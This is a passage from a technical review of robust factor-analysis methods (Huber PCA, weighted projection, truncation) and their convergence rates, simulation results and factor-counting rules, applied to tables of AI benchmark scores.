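Benchmark scores violate most of these conditions. Accuracy is bounded and changes in steps of one question, but this is probably harmless if enough errors fall within the Huber threshold. Dependence between errors is a bigger concern. Two versions of Terminal-Bench can share errors, as can models fine-tuned from the same base model, and if errors are shared widely enough, no loss function can distinguish them from a latent factor.

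The finite-variance condition may be unnecessary. Changing a cell's fitted value by $\delta$ changes its Huber loss by at most $\tau|\delta|$, however large the error is. The theorem already restricts the fitted values to a bounded range, so these changes in loss are bounded, and averages of bounded quantities converge without any moment condition. This is an inference from the form of the loss, not a published extension of the theorem.

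### Several conditions per model

For a stack of tables with $p_1$ benchmarks and $p_2$ conditions, the matrix paper by He and colleagues bounds the error of the weighted method, which applies the Huber loss to each model's whole table:

$$\frac1{p_1}\lVert\hat R-R_0\hat S_1\rVert_F^2+\frac1{p_2}\lVert\hat C-C_0\hat S_2\rVert_F^2+\frac1{T^2}\Big\lVert\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat F_t-\hat S_1F_{0t}\hat S_2\big)\Big\rVert_F^2=O_p\!\left(\frac{1}{\min(p_1p_2,\,Tp_1,\,Tp_2)}\right).$$

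Besides meeting the moment and independence conditions mentioned earlier, the errors must have mean zero, but they need not be symmetric. The threshold grows with the size of the tables as $\tau=\tau'\sqrt{p_1p_2}$ for a constant $\tau'$, and $T\log T/(p_1p_2)$ must tend to zero.

The term for the factor scores sums the errors over all models before squaring, so positive and negative errors cancel. If the estimated scores were one unit too high for half of the models and one unit too low for the other half, the term would be zero. A small value of this term therefore does not guarantee that individual models are ranked correctly.

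The rate is also in doubt. The 2022 text of the matrix paper gives the one above, but *Robust Statistical Inference for Large-dimensional Matrix-valued Time Series via Iterative Huber Regression* attributes a slower rate, $1/\min(p_1,p_2)$, to the same theorem. For two dimensions, the tensor theorem by Barigozzi and colleagues also gives $1/\min(p_1,p_2)$ if the errors have fewer than four moments, and $1/\min(p_1p_2,\,p_1^2,\,p_2^2,\,Tp_1,\,Tp_2)$ if they have at least four. Yong He is an author of all three papers, so the slower rate is safer to rely on. With 84 models, 20 benchmarks and 5 conditions, the rate above is 1/100, the slower rate is 1/5, and the tensor rate for at least four moments is 1/25.

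The cellwise version avoids this problem. The same paper on iterative Huber regression proves the fast rate, $1/\min(p_1p_2,Tp_1,Tp_2)$, when the errors are symmetric and have finite variance. The error measure averages the squared errors of the factor scores over models, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

### What each method requires

| Method | Moments the errors need | Other conditions | Bound on the mean squared error |
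| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA (Bai, 2003) | Eighth | Weak dependence allowed | 1/min(N, T) |
| Cellwise Huber, one score matrix (He and colleagues) | Second | Independent, symmetric | 1/min(N, T) |
| Quantile factors (Chen and colleagues) | None | Independent | 1/min(N, T) |
| Weighted projection (He and colleagues) | Slightly above the second | Independent, T log T small beside p₁p₂ | 1/min(p₁p₂, Tp₁, Tp₂), or the slower 1/min(p₁, p₂) |
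| Truncation (Dijk and Cho) | Order 2 + 2ε, with ε between 0 and 1 | Dependence over time allowed | Depends on ε |

PCA is less fragile than the moment column suggests. The column lists conditions under which someone has proved a guarantee, and a method can work without them. If the factor scores were known, a least-squares loading would be off by $\sum_t f_te_{it}/\sum_t f_t^2$. For independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$, this quantity has variance $\sigma^2/\sum_t f_t^2$, whatever the higher moments are. Estimating the factor scores adds further terms, but Seginer's theorem already implies that PCA can still recover a strong factor when the errors are independent with a common distribution and a finite variance. PCA probably reaches the rate $1/\min(N,T)$ in that case too.

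The Huber theorem has a weaker moment condition than Bai's theory but a stricter assumption about dependence. Bai's theory lets errors be weakly correlated, as in the approximate factor models that economists use, while the Huber and quantile theorems assume independence. The matrix paper describes this assumption as a way to simplify the proofs, so it may be possible to relax it. On paper, the trade-off looks unfavourable for benchmarks, because accuracy scores have finite moments of every order but their errors are correlated.

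### The minimiser and the algorithm

All the Huber theorems describe the global minimum of a non-convex loss. He et al. state that the minimisers cannot feasibly be computed, and they leave the theory of their weighted algorithm to future work because its weights change at every step. The paper that introduces Huber PCA contains no theorem about it. The theorem of Barigozzi et al. does not fill this gap. A single score matrix is the one-dimensional case, where their formulas for the Huber loss give a bound of order 1, which does not shrink as the matrix grows.

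The software's default also departs from the cellwise theorems by re-estimating the threshold $\tau$ in every regression instead of keeping it fixed. This makes little difference in a very large table, where the estimates stabilize, but they do not stabilize with 12 benchmarks per model.

Least squares has better theory on this point. According to He and colleagues, the two-step projection estimate of the benchmark loadings has a squared error of order

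$$\frac{1}{Tp_2}+\frac{1}{(Tp_1)^2}+\frac{1}{(p_1p_2)^2},$$

and this describes what the algorithm computes. With 84 models, 20 benchmarks and 5 conditions it comes to about 1/400, compared with 1/100 for the joint bound on the exact minimiser. The proof requires eight moments, though.

An analyst can use simulated data to detect when an algorithm has missed the minimum. The true loadings and factor scores are known in such data, and the exact minimiser cannot have a higher loss than they do, so a fit with a higher loss has stopped too early or in a local minimum. A fit with a lower loss than the true values can still miss the minimum. In a small table, even the exact minimiser can be badly wrong, as in the earlier example of a model with a factor score of 5, where the wrong loading had a lower loss than the true one.

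### Why the weights on whole tables even out

Weighted projection helps only if some models get less weight than others. Under the theorem's assumption of independent errors, the differences in weight disappear as the tables grow. The argument below is an inference from the formulas in the matrix paper.

1. At the true loadings and factor scores, the residual table of model $t$ is its error table $E_t$, with norm $d_t=\lVert E_t\rVert_F$.
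2. If all errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the law of large numbers gives $d_t^2/(p_1p_2)\to\sigma^2$, so $d_t$ is close to $\sigma\sqrt{p_1p_2}$ for every model.
3. The threshold is $\tau'\sqrt{p_1p_2}$, so the weight $\min(1,\tau/d_t)$ approaches $\min(1,\tau'/\sigma)$, which is the same number for every model.
4. A common weight multiplies the matrices $M_c$ and $M_r$ by a constant and leaves their eigenvectors unchanged. The fit becomes the least-squares fit.

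In this setting, the theorem shows that using the weights does no harm, but not that it improves on least squares. The argument also explains why weighted projection does not need symmetric errors: a fit with equal weights targets the mean, as least squares does. It suggests that the slower rate of $1/\min(p_1,p_2)$ reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of the estimator.

How large the tables must be before the weights are nearly equal depends on the tails of the errors. With normal errors, even small tables are enough. When the errors are independent and follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the average squared error varies by an amount of order $(p_1p_2)^{-1/3}$, so the weights stay unequal in much larger tables. Even then, the benefit of weighting seems small. In one simulation with such errors and 20 tables of 400 cells each, *Robust Statistical Inference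 for Large-dimensional Matrix-valued Time Series via Iterative Huber Regression* reports an average error in the row-loading space of 0.246 for weighted projection, 0.260 for least squares and 0.121 for cellwise Huber regression.

The weights remain useful when some models are noisier than others on the whole table. Suppose 90% of models have errors with standard deviation 1 and the other 10% have errors three times as large. If the factor scores are known and unrelated to the noise, the variance of a least-squares loading is proportional to $0.9+0.1\times9=1.8$. Setting $\tau'=1$ gives the noisy models a weight of 1/3, and the variance factor becomes

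$$\frac{0.9\times1+0.1\times\tfrac19\times9}{\left(0.9+0.1\times\tfrac13\right)^2}=1.15.$$

The best possible weights would give 1.10. A poorly suited scaffold or few runs could produce such differences between models. Many simulations that favour weighted projection create a similar situation by having all the errors in a table share random scales, which violates the theorem's independence assumption.

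### How much precision the Huber loss gains

Because the rates are the same, the comparison between cellwise Huber regression and least squares depends on the constants. He and colleagues also derive the limiting distribution of the estimates, under the added condition that $N$ and $T$ grow in proportion. With one factor and identically distributed errors, their formula for a loading simplifies to

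$$\sqrt T\,(\hat l_i-l_i)\to\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{V(\tau)}{\sigma_f^2}\right),\qquad V(\tau)=\frac{\mathrm E[\min(e^2,\tau^2)]}{P(|e|\le\tau)^2},$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the mean squared factor score. The numerator is the variance of an error's pull after the cap. The denominator accounts for the errors beyond the threshold, whose pull no longer changes when the estimate moves. As the threshold goes to infinity, $V$ becomes the variance of the errors, which is the value for least squares.

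For t errors with three degrees of freedom and $\tau=1.5$, the calculation runs as follows. The share of errors within the threshold is 0.769, and these contribute 0.418 to the numerator. The remaining 23.1% contribute $0.231\times1.5^2=0.519$. So

$$V(1.5)=\frac{0.418+0.519}{0.769^2}=1.58.$$

These errors have a variance of 3, so the Huber loss reduces the variance of an estimated loading by 47% and its standard error by 27% compared with least squares. Least squares would need 1.9 times as many models for the same precision. The table gives $V$ for other thresholds, with a standard deviation of 1 for the normal errors and 1.73 for the t errors.

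| Threshold τ | Normal errors | t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 (absolute loss) | 1.57 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| 1.5 | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| Infinite (least squares) | 1 | 3 |

For the t errors, no regular estimator can have an asymptotic variance below 1.5, and the Huber estimator comes within about 5% of that bound at any threshold from 0.5 to 1.5. The software's default rule would settle at a threshold of about 1.53 for these errors.

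A gain of this size is also possible when all moments are finite. The earlier mixture of 99% normal errors and 1% errors of size 10, now with either sign equally likely, has finite moments and a variance of 1.99, while $V(1.5)$ is 1.08. This mixture is probably the better guide for benchmarks, where rare faults matter more than whether moments exist.

The same multiplier applies to factor scores, with $N$ in place of $T$. If a model has 12 benchmark scores with loadings of 1 and errors from this mixture, the standard error of its factor score is 0.41 with least squares and 0.30 with the Huber loss. A normal approximation based on 12 scores is rough, and the formula ignores the error in the loadings.

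The proportional growth of $N$ and $T$ matters for loadings, because PCA loadings have a bias of order $1/N$ when some benchmarks are noisier than others, and Huber loadings presumably do too. With 12 benchmarks and 96 models, $1/N$ is 0.08 and $1/\sqrt T$ is 0.10, so a confidence interval based on the formula could be off-centre by a large part of its width. With Kearns's 19 benchmarks and 4,395 models, the figures are 0.05 and 0.015, so the bias could be larger than the standard error.

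### Skewed errors and a growing threshold

The cellwise theorems assume symmetry so that the capped pulls of positive and negative errors cancel on average. Skewed errors can have a mean of zero and still have an average capped pull that is not zero. Suppose 90% of errors are +1 point and 10% are −9 points. Their mean is zero, so least squares is centred correctly. The Huber centre $m$ solves

$$0.9\,(1-m)=0.1\,\tau,\qquad m=1-\frac{\tau}{9},$$

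for thresholds up to 9. With $\tau=1.5$, the fit is centred 0.83 points too high, and more data do not reduce this bias.

Large errors on bounded tests tend to be downward for strong models and upward for weak ones. If the strong models have the errors above and the weak models have the same errors with opposite signs, the Huber fit places the strong models 0.83 points too high and the weak ones 0.83 points too low, which widens the gap between them by 1.7 points. If all models had errors with the same skew, their factor scores would shift by about the same amount and the ranking would not change.

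Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. If the errors of −9 come from a failed parser, the +1 is the model's proper result and the mean is misleading. If the model is an agent that actually fails in one run out of ten, the low scores are part of its performance and the mean is the right target. The theorems cannot settle which target to use, because the two are equal when errors are symmetric.

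If the mean is the target, a threshold that grows with the sample removes the bias in the limit. For mean-zero errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the average capped pull is at most $\sigma^2/\tau$, because errors beyond $\tau$ are rare. The random error in an average of $T$ scores is about $\sigma/\sqrt T$, and the largest of $N$ such random errors is about $\sigma\sqrt{\log N/T}$. Setting the bias equal to this gives

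$$\tau\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{\log N}}.$$

Fan and colleagues recommend a threshold of this order for robust means. They apply it to each entry of the covariance matrix and then run PCA on the result. Each entry is a mean of products of two scores. These products generally have a finite variance only if the scores have finite fourth moments, so this method needs more than finite second moments.

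A larger threshold protects less against wrong scores. For 96 models and 12 benchmarks, the formula gives a threshold of $6.2\sigma$ for the loadings. An error of $10\sigma$ would then keep 62% of the influence it would have under squared loss, compared with 13% at a threshold of $1.345\sigma$. Applying the same reasoning to factor scores swaps $N$ and $T$ and gives a threshold of $\sigma\sqrt{12/\log 96}$, or $1.6\sigma$. That is close to the usual fixed value, so with 12 benchmarks the bias in the factor scores can be reduced only a little. The theorems for Huber factor models cover only a fixed threshold or, for the weighted method, one that grows with the number of cells per table.

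Dijk and Cho truncate the data instead. They replace every score beyond $\tau$ by $\tau$ with the same sign, and then run PCA on the truncated table. For $n$ observations of $p$ variables, they let the truncation level grow and bound the largest error in the covariance matrix:

$$\tau\asymp\left(\frac{n}{\log p\,\log^2 n}\right)^{\frac{1}{2+2\epsilon}},\qquad \max_{i,j}\big|\hat\Gamma_{ij}-\Gamma_{ij}\big|=O_p\!\left(\Big(\frac{\log p\,\log^2 n}{n}\Big)^{\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}}\right).$$

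As $\epsilon$ approaches 1, the data have nearly four moments and the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. For t errors with three degrees of freedom, $\epsilon$ must stay below one half, so the rate is at best about $n^{-1/3}$, and halving the error takes eight times as many models instead of four. With 96 models and 12 benchmarks, the expression in the bound is about 0.8 at $\epsilon=0.5$. The bound is useless at this size because the entries of a correlation matrix cannot exceed 1 anyway.

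Truncation also acts on the score rather than the residual, so it cannot catch a wrong score that would be normal for another model. In the 5 × 4 table, truncating at 2 changes the wrong score from −3 to −2, which leaves most of the error. This raises the loading of the fourth benchmark from 0 to only 0.29, while one pass of cellwise Huber regression raises it to 0.83.

Dijk and Cho choose the truncation level by cross-validation. They divide each series by its median absolute deviation, split the data into an earlier and a later half, and select the level at which the truncated covariance matrix of each half best matches the untruncated matrix of the other. For AI models, a random split would make more sense because later models are generally stronger. A single extreme score would also distort the untruncated matrix used for comparison.

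### The theorems at benchmark size

The rates describe the error as both dimensions grow, but benchmark tables are small in at least one. The last column below shows the size of the error if the unknown constant in the theorem for one score matrix were 1, so that the tables can be compared with each other.

| Complete table | Models × benchmarks | min(N, T) | 1/√min(N, T) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
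| BenchPress data, largest complete blocks | 42 × 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| | 11 × 7 | 7 | 0.38 |
| | 7 × 10 | 7 | 0.38 |
| | 6 × 13 | 6 | 0.41 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 × 10 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Zhu, complete rows | 96 × 12 | 12 | 0.29 |
| Kearns | 4,395 × 19 | 19 | 0.23 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | 27 | 0.19 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | 44 | 0.15 |

The theorem gives a tighter bound for the table of 60 models than for the one with 4,395 because the first has more benchmarks. This ordering is reasonable for factor scores, since a model's abilities can be estimated only from its own results. But the theorem gives the same bound for loadings, where it is too pessimistic about large samples of models.

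The smaller dimension of the BenchPress table is 84, but most of its cells are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that even requiring at least 20 scores per model and 12 per benchmark, which leaves 41 models and 69 benchmarks, fills only 47.8% of the cells. The theorems above assume complete tables, so they do not apply to the full table or the filtered one.

For weighted projection, the condition that $T\log T/(p_1p_2)$ tends to zero is also far from met. With 84 models, 20 benchmarks and 5 conditions, the ratio is

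$$\frac{84\times\log 84}{20\times5}=\frac{372}{100}=3.7.$$

Adding models makes the condition harder to meet, presumably because the proof has to control the residual norms of all the tables at once, and with more tables, one norm is more likely to deviate too far. The portfolio data that He and colleagues analyse do not comfortably meet the condition either. Five years of monthly 10 × 10 tables give a ratio of 2.5 and fifteen years give 9.3, yet the weights still helped a little. The method may therefore work even when the ratio is so high that the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

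The ratio is only 0.38 for the seven models that Hua and colleagues tested on three benchmarks with twelve prompts, but with so few models, $Tp_1=21$ limits the rate. For 84 models, reducing the ratio to 0.1 would require about 3,700 scores per model, or 744 benchmarks under five conditions each.

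## Simulation results: recovering the factors and counting them

In simulations, the Huber methods match least squares when errors are normal and usually recover the factors better when errors are heavy-tailed. The improvement is larger for loadings than for factor scores. When counting the factors in a single table, however, the Huber rule makes about as many mistakes as an ordinary eigenvalue rule. The simulations test the algorithms themselves, which the convergence theorems do not cover. None of the simulations uses data modeled on a leaderboard, so any conclusion about AI benchmarks is an inference.

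### A distance between factor spaces

Both of the main simulation studies measure how far the estimated factors lie from the true ones with the same formula. Let $A$ and $B$ be matrices with orthonormal columns that span the estimated and the true space, and let $a$ and $b$ be their numbers of columns. The distance is

$$\mathcal D(A,B)=\sqrt{1-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top BB^\top)}{\max(a,b)}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the spaces coincide and 1 if they are orthogonal. With one factor, it is the sine of the angle between the two loading vectors. In the 5 × 4 table with one wrong score, PCA's loadings of (1, 1, 1, 0) are 0.50 from the true ones, and the loadings from iterative Huber regression, (1, 1, 1, 0.82), are 0.08 from them.

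With three factors, the squared distance is the average of three squared sines, so a method that recovers two factors perfectly and misses the third entirely has a distance of $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58. An average distance of 0.16 over many runs can therefore mean either that every run is slightly off or that most runs are accurate and a few miss a whole factor.

### One score matrix

In their paper on Huber PCA, He and colleagues simulated 500 datasets for each design. Every dataset has three factors and loadings drawn from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the average loading error, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, for datasets with 100 independent rows and 100 columns.

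| Factors and errors | PCA | Huber PCA | Iterative Huber regression | Quantile factors | Robust two-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both normal | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.10 (0.01) | 0.13 (0.01) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Jointly t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.20 (0.06) | 0.14 (0.03) | 0.15 (0.04) | 0.15 (0.02) | 0.12 (0.01) |
| Normal factors, multivariate t errors | 0.27 (0.16) | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.18 (0.13) | 0.15 (0.04) | 0.13 (0.01) |
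| Both α-stable | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.02) | 0.13 (0.12) | 0.12 (0.01) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Skewed t factors, α-stable errors | 0.15 (0.12) | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.12 (0.10) | 0.12 (0.01) | 0.15 (0.02) |

With normal data, the Huber methods cost nothing measurable. Doubling both dimensions lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.07, as the rate $1/\sqrt{\min(N,T)}$ predicts.

In the jointly t design, one random scale multiplies both the factor scores and the errors of a row, so a model with large errors also has extreme abilities. The two-step method assumes data of this kind and does best. Huber PCA reduces PCA's loading error by almost a third, but it reduces the error in the factor scores only from 0.12 to 0.11, so someone ranking AI models would gain little from it in this design.

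For the design with normal factors, the paper's text describes multivariate t errors with three degrees of freedom, but one results table labels them α-stable. The results are consistent with the text. These t errors have a variance of 3, so with 100 columns the factor-score error should be about $\sqrt{3/100}=0.17$, and Huber PCA's is 0.18. Its loading error is lower, at 0.13, because weights can keep noisy rows from distorting the loadings but cannot make a noisy row's own factor score more precise. In the α-stable design, the two estimation errors are nearly equal (0.11 and 0.12).

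This is also the design where PCA does worst. Its average error of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.16, is roughly what we would expect if PCA lost one of the three factors in about a quarter of the runs and had an error of 0.17 in the others. Presumably a very noisy row produced a false factor that replaced a true one.

Huber PCA's results depend partly on its starting point, because the published algorithm makes a single pass from the two-step estimate. He and colleagues found that further passes hardly help. That pass raises the loading error from 0.12 to 0.14 in the jointly t design but lowers it from 0.15 to 0.11 with skewed factors. The difference is larger when errors are also correlated across rows and columns, with loading errors of 0.24 for the two-step method, 0.19 for PCA and 0.14 for Huber PCA. Correlated errors violate the independence assumption of the Huber theorem, but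 in most designs they made the Huber methods only slightly less accurate.

The quantile method estimates the loading and factor spaces accurately in every design, but the relative squared error of its common component has an interquartile range of 1 to 2 in most designs, compared with 0.14 at most for the other methods when errors are independent. A likely cause is that the software mismatches the signs of the loadings and factor scores when it combines them. Reversing the sign of one of three equally strong factors adds about 4/3 to the relative error but leaves both spaces unchanged.

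### Infinite variance

An α-stable distribution is normal at α = 2 and has infinite variance at any α below 2. He and colleagues use α = 1.9, so most errors look like draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.4, but the largest of 10,000 errors is typically near 37.

The two Huber methods have similar average errors here, and the paper calls their performance comparable, but the spreads of their errors differ a lot. In the α-stable design, the standard deviation is 0.12 for iterative Huber regression, almost the same as PCA's 0.13, but only 0.02 for Huber PCA. If iterative Huber regression lost one factor in about 6% of runs, that would explain both the mean and the spread of its errors. This failure rate is plausible because an error has to exceed about 140 to outweigh a true factor in this design, and by the distribution's tail formula about 8% of tables contain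 an error that large.

The starting values probably explain the difference. Iterative Huber regression starts from PCA. If PCA has replaced a true factor with one enormous error, the row containing that error has an extreme factor score and therefore high leverage, and the Huber loss does not limit the effect of leverage. Starting the regressions from Huber PCA or the two-step estimate might prevent this, but He and colleagues do not report trying it.

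The paper also tests all five methods on real data, three sets of 100 stock portfolios from June 2015 to May 2022. Each fit uses the previous 72 months, which leaves only 12 months for testing. In one set, the average monthly return was −1.04% with PCA and 0.08% with Huber PCA. The monthly returns had a standard deviation of about 7 points, so each average has a standard error of about 2 points and the comparison is very weak evidence that either method is better.

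### Wrong cells and wrong rows

The simulations by Centofanti and colleagues are closer to the problem of a failed answer parser, because they insert wrong values into otherwise normal data. Each dataset has 100 rows, 20 or 200 columns, and two components that explain 90% of the variance. One scenario adds up to 6 units to a random 20% of cells. Another replaces 20% of rows with rows from a shifted distribution, and a third alters 10% of cells and replaces 10% of rows in the same ways.

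The simulations compare cellPCA, which weights both cells and rows, with versions that weight only one or the other. Ordinary PCA breaks down with either scattered wrong cells or wrong rows. The row-only version breaks down with scattered wrong cells, and the cell-only version breaks down with wrong rows. cellPCA does well in all three scenarios and is only slightly worse than ordinary PCA on clean data.

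The row-only version resembles Huber PCA and the cell-only version resembles iterative Huber regression, although both versions use a bounded loss instead of the Huber loss. By analogy, Huber PCA should struggle when many models each have a wrong score. But the contamination here is extreme. With 20 columns and 20% of cells wrong, only about 1% of rows contain no wrong cell, compared with 82% if 1% of cells were wrong.

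Factor scores may need separate protection from extreme values. Barigozzi, Cho and Maeng (2025), in *Tail-robust factor modelling of vector and tensor time series in high dimensions*, cap extreme values before estimating the loadings. Their theory does not require capping the values again before computing factor scores, but they report strong numerical evidence for doing so. This is consistent with the small worked examples, in which Huber PCA corrected the loading but left the best model's factor score wrong.

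### Several conditions per model

For data with a whole table per model, He and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each design in *Matrix Factor Analysis*. They used three row factors and three column factors and drew the loadings uniformly between −1 and 1. The next table gives the average error in the row loadings.

| Data | Errors | α-PCA | Plain projection | Weighted projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
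| 20 tables of 20 × 20 | Normal | 0.112 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 20 tables of 20 × 20 | Matrix t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.375 | 0.283 | 0.145 |
| 200 tables of 20 × 200 | Normal | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 200 tables of 20 × 200 | Matrix t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.238 | 0.058 | 0.009 |

Weighting halves the error in the small heavy-tailed design and reduces it by 85% in the large one. Most of the gain in the large design seems to come from avoiding rare failures. Plain projection's error there is 0.058 with a standard deviation of 0.148, about what one would expect if it lost a row factor in 9% of runs and was nearly exact in the rest. Weighting also improves the estimates of the common components, reducing their mean squared error in the small design from 0.123 to 0.041.

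These designs favour a method that gives each table one weight. In a matrix t distribution, every table has its own random covariance matrix, so very large errors tend to occur together in a few tables, which the algorithm can discount as a whole. This clustering violates the theorem's assumption of independent errors. Weighting helped only a little with independent t errors, so the large gain seems to depend on errors that affect a whole table. In AI scores, testing a model with a faulty scaffold under every condition would cause such errors, but isolated mistakes would not.

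### Rules for counting factors

All of these comparisons gave the methods the correct number of factors. In practice, an analyst has to estimate this number, and estimates in the studies of AI models described earlier range from one to eight.

The eigenvalue ratio is the simplest rule. It orders the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and places the cut at the largest relative drop:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{j\le k_{\max}}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_{j+1}}.$$

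In Zhu's twelve-benchmark data, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is 9.53/0.91, or 10.5. The last ten eigenvalues add up to 1.56, so the third is at least 0.156 and the ratio of the second to the third is at most 5.8. The rule would not choose two factors because the drop after the general factor is larger, whatever the second component measures. A version for heavy-tailed data applies the same ratio to the Kendall's tau matrix, an average of scaled differences between pairs of rows. The two-step method also uses this matrix.

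Rank minimisation, which He and colleagues use in the Huber PCA paper, starts from a fit with more factors than necessary.

1. Choose a number $k$ that is certainly too large and fit $k$ factors with the Huber loss.
2. Apply the usual normalisation and compute the variance of each factor's scores.
3. Count the factors whose variance exceeds $P=\min(N,T)^{-1/3}$.

As the table grows, the variance of a true factor approaches a positive value, while the variance of a surplus factor shrinks like $1/\min(N,T)$. A threshold that shrinks more slowly than this eventually falls between the two. He et al. prove that the estimated number of factors is then correct with probability approaching one, if the errors meet the conditions of their cellwise theorem.

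The recommended threshold is too high for a small table of standardised benchmarks. Under this normalisation, a factor's variance in the least-squares fit equals its share of the total variance, and a Huber fit should give similar values if outliers are few. With 12 benchmarks the threshold is 0.44, so a factor must explain 44% of the total variance to count, and at most two factors can do so. Even with 44 benchmarks, the limit is three. In the simulations the data are not standardised, so each factor has a variance of about 1 and easily passes the threshold of 0.22.

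For data with several conditions per model, He and colleagues use a robust iterative eigenvalue ratio to estimate the numbers of row and column factors. The weighted matrix for the row factors depends on the column loadings, and the matrix for the column factors depends on the row loadings, so neither number can be estimated first.

1. Set both counts to a maximum, such as 10, and estimate the loadings by α-PCA.
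2. Compute the weighted matrix $M_c^w$ and use its eigenvalue ratio to update the number of row factors.
3. Update the row loadings, compute $M_r^w$, and update the number of column factors and the column loadings in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both counts stay the same.

Barigozzi and colleagues propose a modified eigenvalue ratio for arrays with more dimensions and prove that it is consistent no matter how fast the dimensions grow relative to each other.

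Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those of random data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* cites a 2020 variant that creates the random data by multiplying the table's entries by random signs. This destroys the factor structure but leaves each entry's size unchanged. A single huge error therefore produces a large eigenvalue in the sign-flipped tables too, so the method should not count it as a factor.

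A strong general factor distorts this comparison because it also inflates the eigenvalues of the random tables. In a 96 × 12 table of standardised scores with random signs, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.8, twice Zhu's second eigenvalue of 0.91. An analyst would have to subtract the general factor first and then randomly flip the signs of the residuals, which lowers the limit to about 0.4.

Held-out prediction, which BenchPress used to choose two factors, keeps the number of factors that best predicts hidden scores, without using eigenvalues. With heavy-tailed errors, the measure of prediction error should also be robust. Suppose one of 115 hidden scores is wrong by 10 standard deviations, and the one-factor and two-factor predictions for it differ by 0.3 standard deviations. That difference alone changes the mean squared error by about 0.05, while the second component in Zhu's data could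 lower the mean squared error by at most 0.08. The same difference in predictions would change the mean absolute error by less than 0.003.

### Effective dimensionality

For AI benchmarks, Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose a number that need not be whole. Their effective dimensionality is

$$\mathrm{ED}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

which equals 1 if one component explains everything and $K$ if $K$ components share the variance equally. On the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard, with 4,576 models, it is 1.7. For Zhu's data, the formula gives about 1.6.

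Sha and Zhao present effective dimensionality as an upper bound on how many skills a benchmark distinguishes. BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark analysed problem by problem, has an effective dimensionality of 29, but only eight or nine of its components are larger than those from randomly permuted data. Part of this gap comes from pass/fail scoring, which roughly doubles the estimate. A table with three columns cannot have an effective dimensionality above 3.

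The measure is also sensitive to outliers. For the 5 × 4 table, the single wrong score raises it from 1 to 1.8.

### How often the rules are right

He et al. tested the rules for counting factors in a single score matrix on simulated data with three true factors. The next table gives the number of runs, out of 500, in which the count was wrong.

| Data | Size | Eigenvalue ratio | Rank minimisation with Huber PCA | Kendall's tau ratio |
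| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 100 × 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 100 × 100 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 100 × 100 | 64 | 68 | 0 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 200 × 200 | 42 | 26 | 0 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom, correlated errors | 100 × 100 | 104 | 85 | 7 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom, correlated errors | 200 × 200 | 50 | 41 | 0 |

With three degrees of freedom and a 100 × 100 table, rank minimisation miscounts the factors in 68 runs, finding too few in 60 and too many in 8. The ordinary eigenvalue ratio overcounts about as often as it undercounts. Rank minimisation does about equally badly when it is based on iterative Huber regression (69 wrong counts) or quantile factors (67). The errors therefore seem to come from the counting rule rather than the loss.

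Kendall's tau clearly performs best, but every dataset in this comparison is elliptical, as the method assumes. He and colleagues did not repeat the counting test with skewed or α-stable data. Hu and colleagues' earlier evidence on false factors also comes from elliptical data. They kept only runs in which the last true eigenvalue was at least 15% larger than the next one, which excluded datasets where noise was almost as strong as a real factor.

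In the simulations with several conditions, the robust iterative ratio was the best method in nearly every heavy-tailed design. When the errors followed a matrix t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it found both counts in 36% of runs at the smallest size and 87% at the largest. The same rule without weights found both in 31% and 70%. A method based on thresholding correlations did better at the smallest size, with 48%, but fell to 2% at the next size and then to zero. The study lists every wrong count as an undercount, so in these designs heavy tails made the methods miss real factors rather than detect false ones.

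The results are less clear on real data because the methods disagree. On the table of 100 stock portfolios, the robust ratio found one row factor and two column factors, the unweighted ratio found two row factors and one column factor, and other methods found one of each or two of each. Nobody knows the true numbers, so the example cannot show which method is right. It suggests that anyone counting factors in AI benchmark scores should state which method they used.

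### When a real skill looks like an error

A robust fit can hide a minor factor. Suppose a one-factor fit to 96 models and 12 benchmarks leaves ordinary residuals with a standard deviation of 0.45, and five specialised models each score 2 units above the prediction on the same three benchmarks. If we ignore the ordinary errors, a second factor that fits these 15 scores would reduce the squared-error loss (half the sum of squared residuals) by 30. With a Huber threshold of 0.61, it would reduce the loss by only 15.5, so the robust fit gives about half as much support for including the factor.

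The size of the residuals matters more than their number. If 40 models instead score 0.7 above the prediction on three benchmarks, the second factor reduces half the sum of squares by 29.4 and the Huber loss by 28.9. The Huber loss therefore mostly discounts skills that are strong and rare, as a newly developed skill might be when it first appears on a leaderboard.

Other robust methods also discount such skills. Huber PCA would give each of the five specialised models a weight of about 0.4 in the one-factor fit, and cellPCA would give their 15 unusual scores no weight, because those scores lie more than four standard deviations from the prediction.

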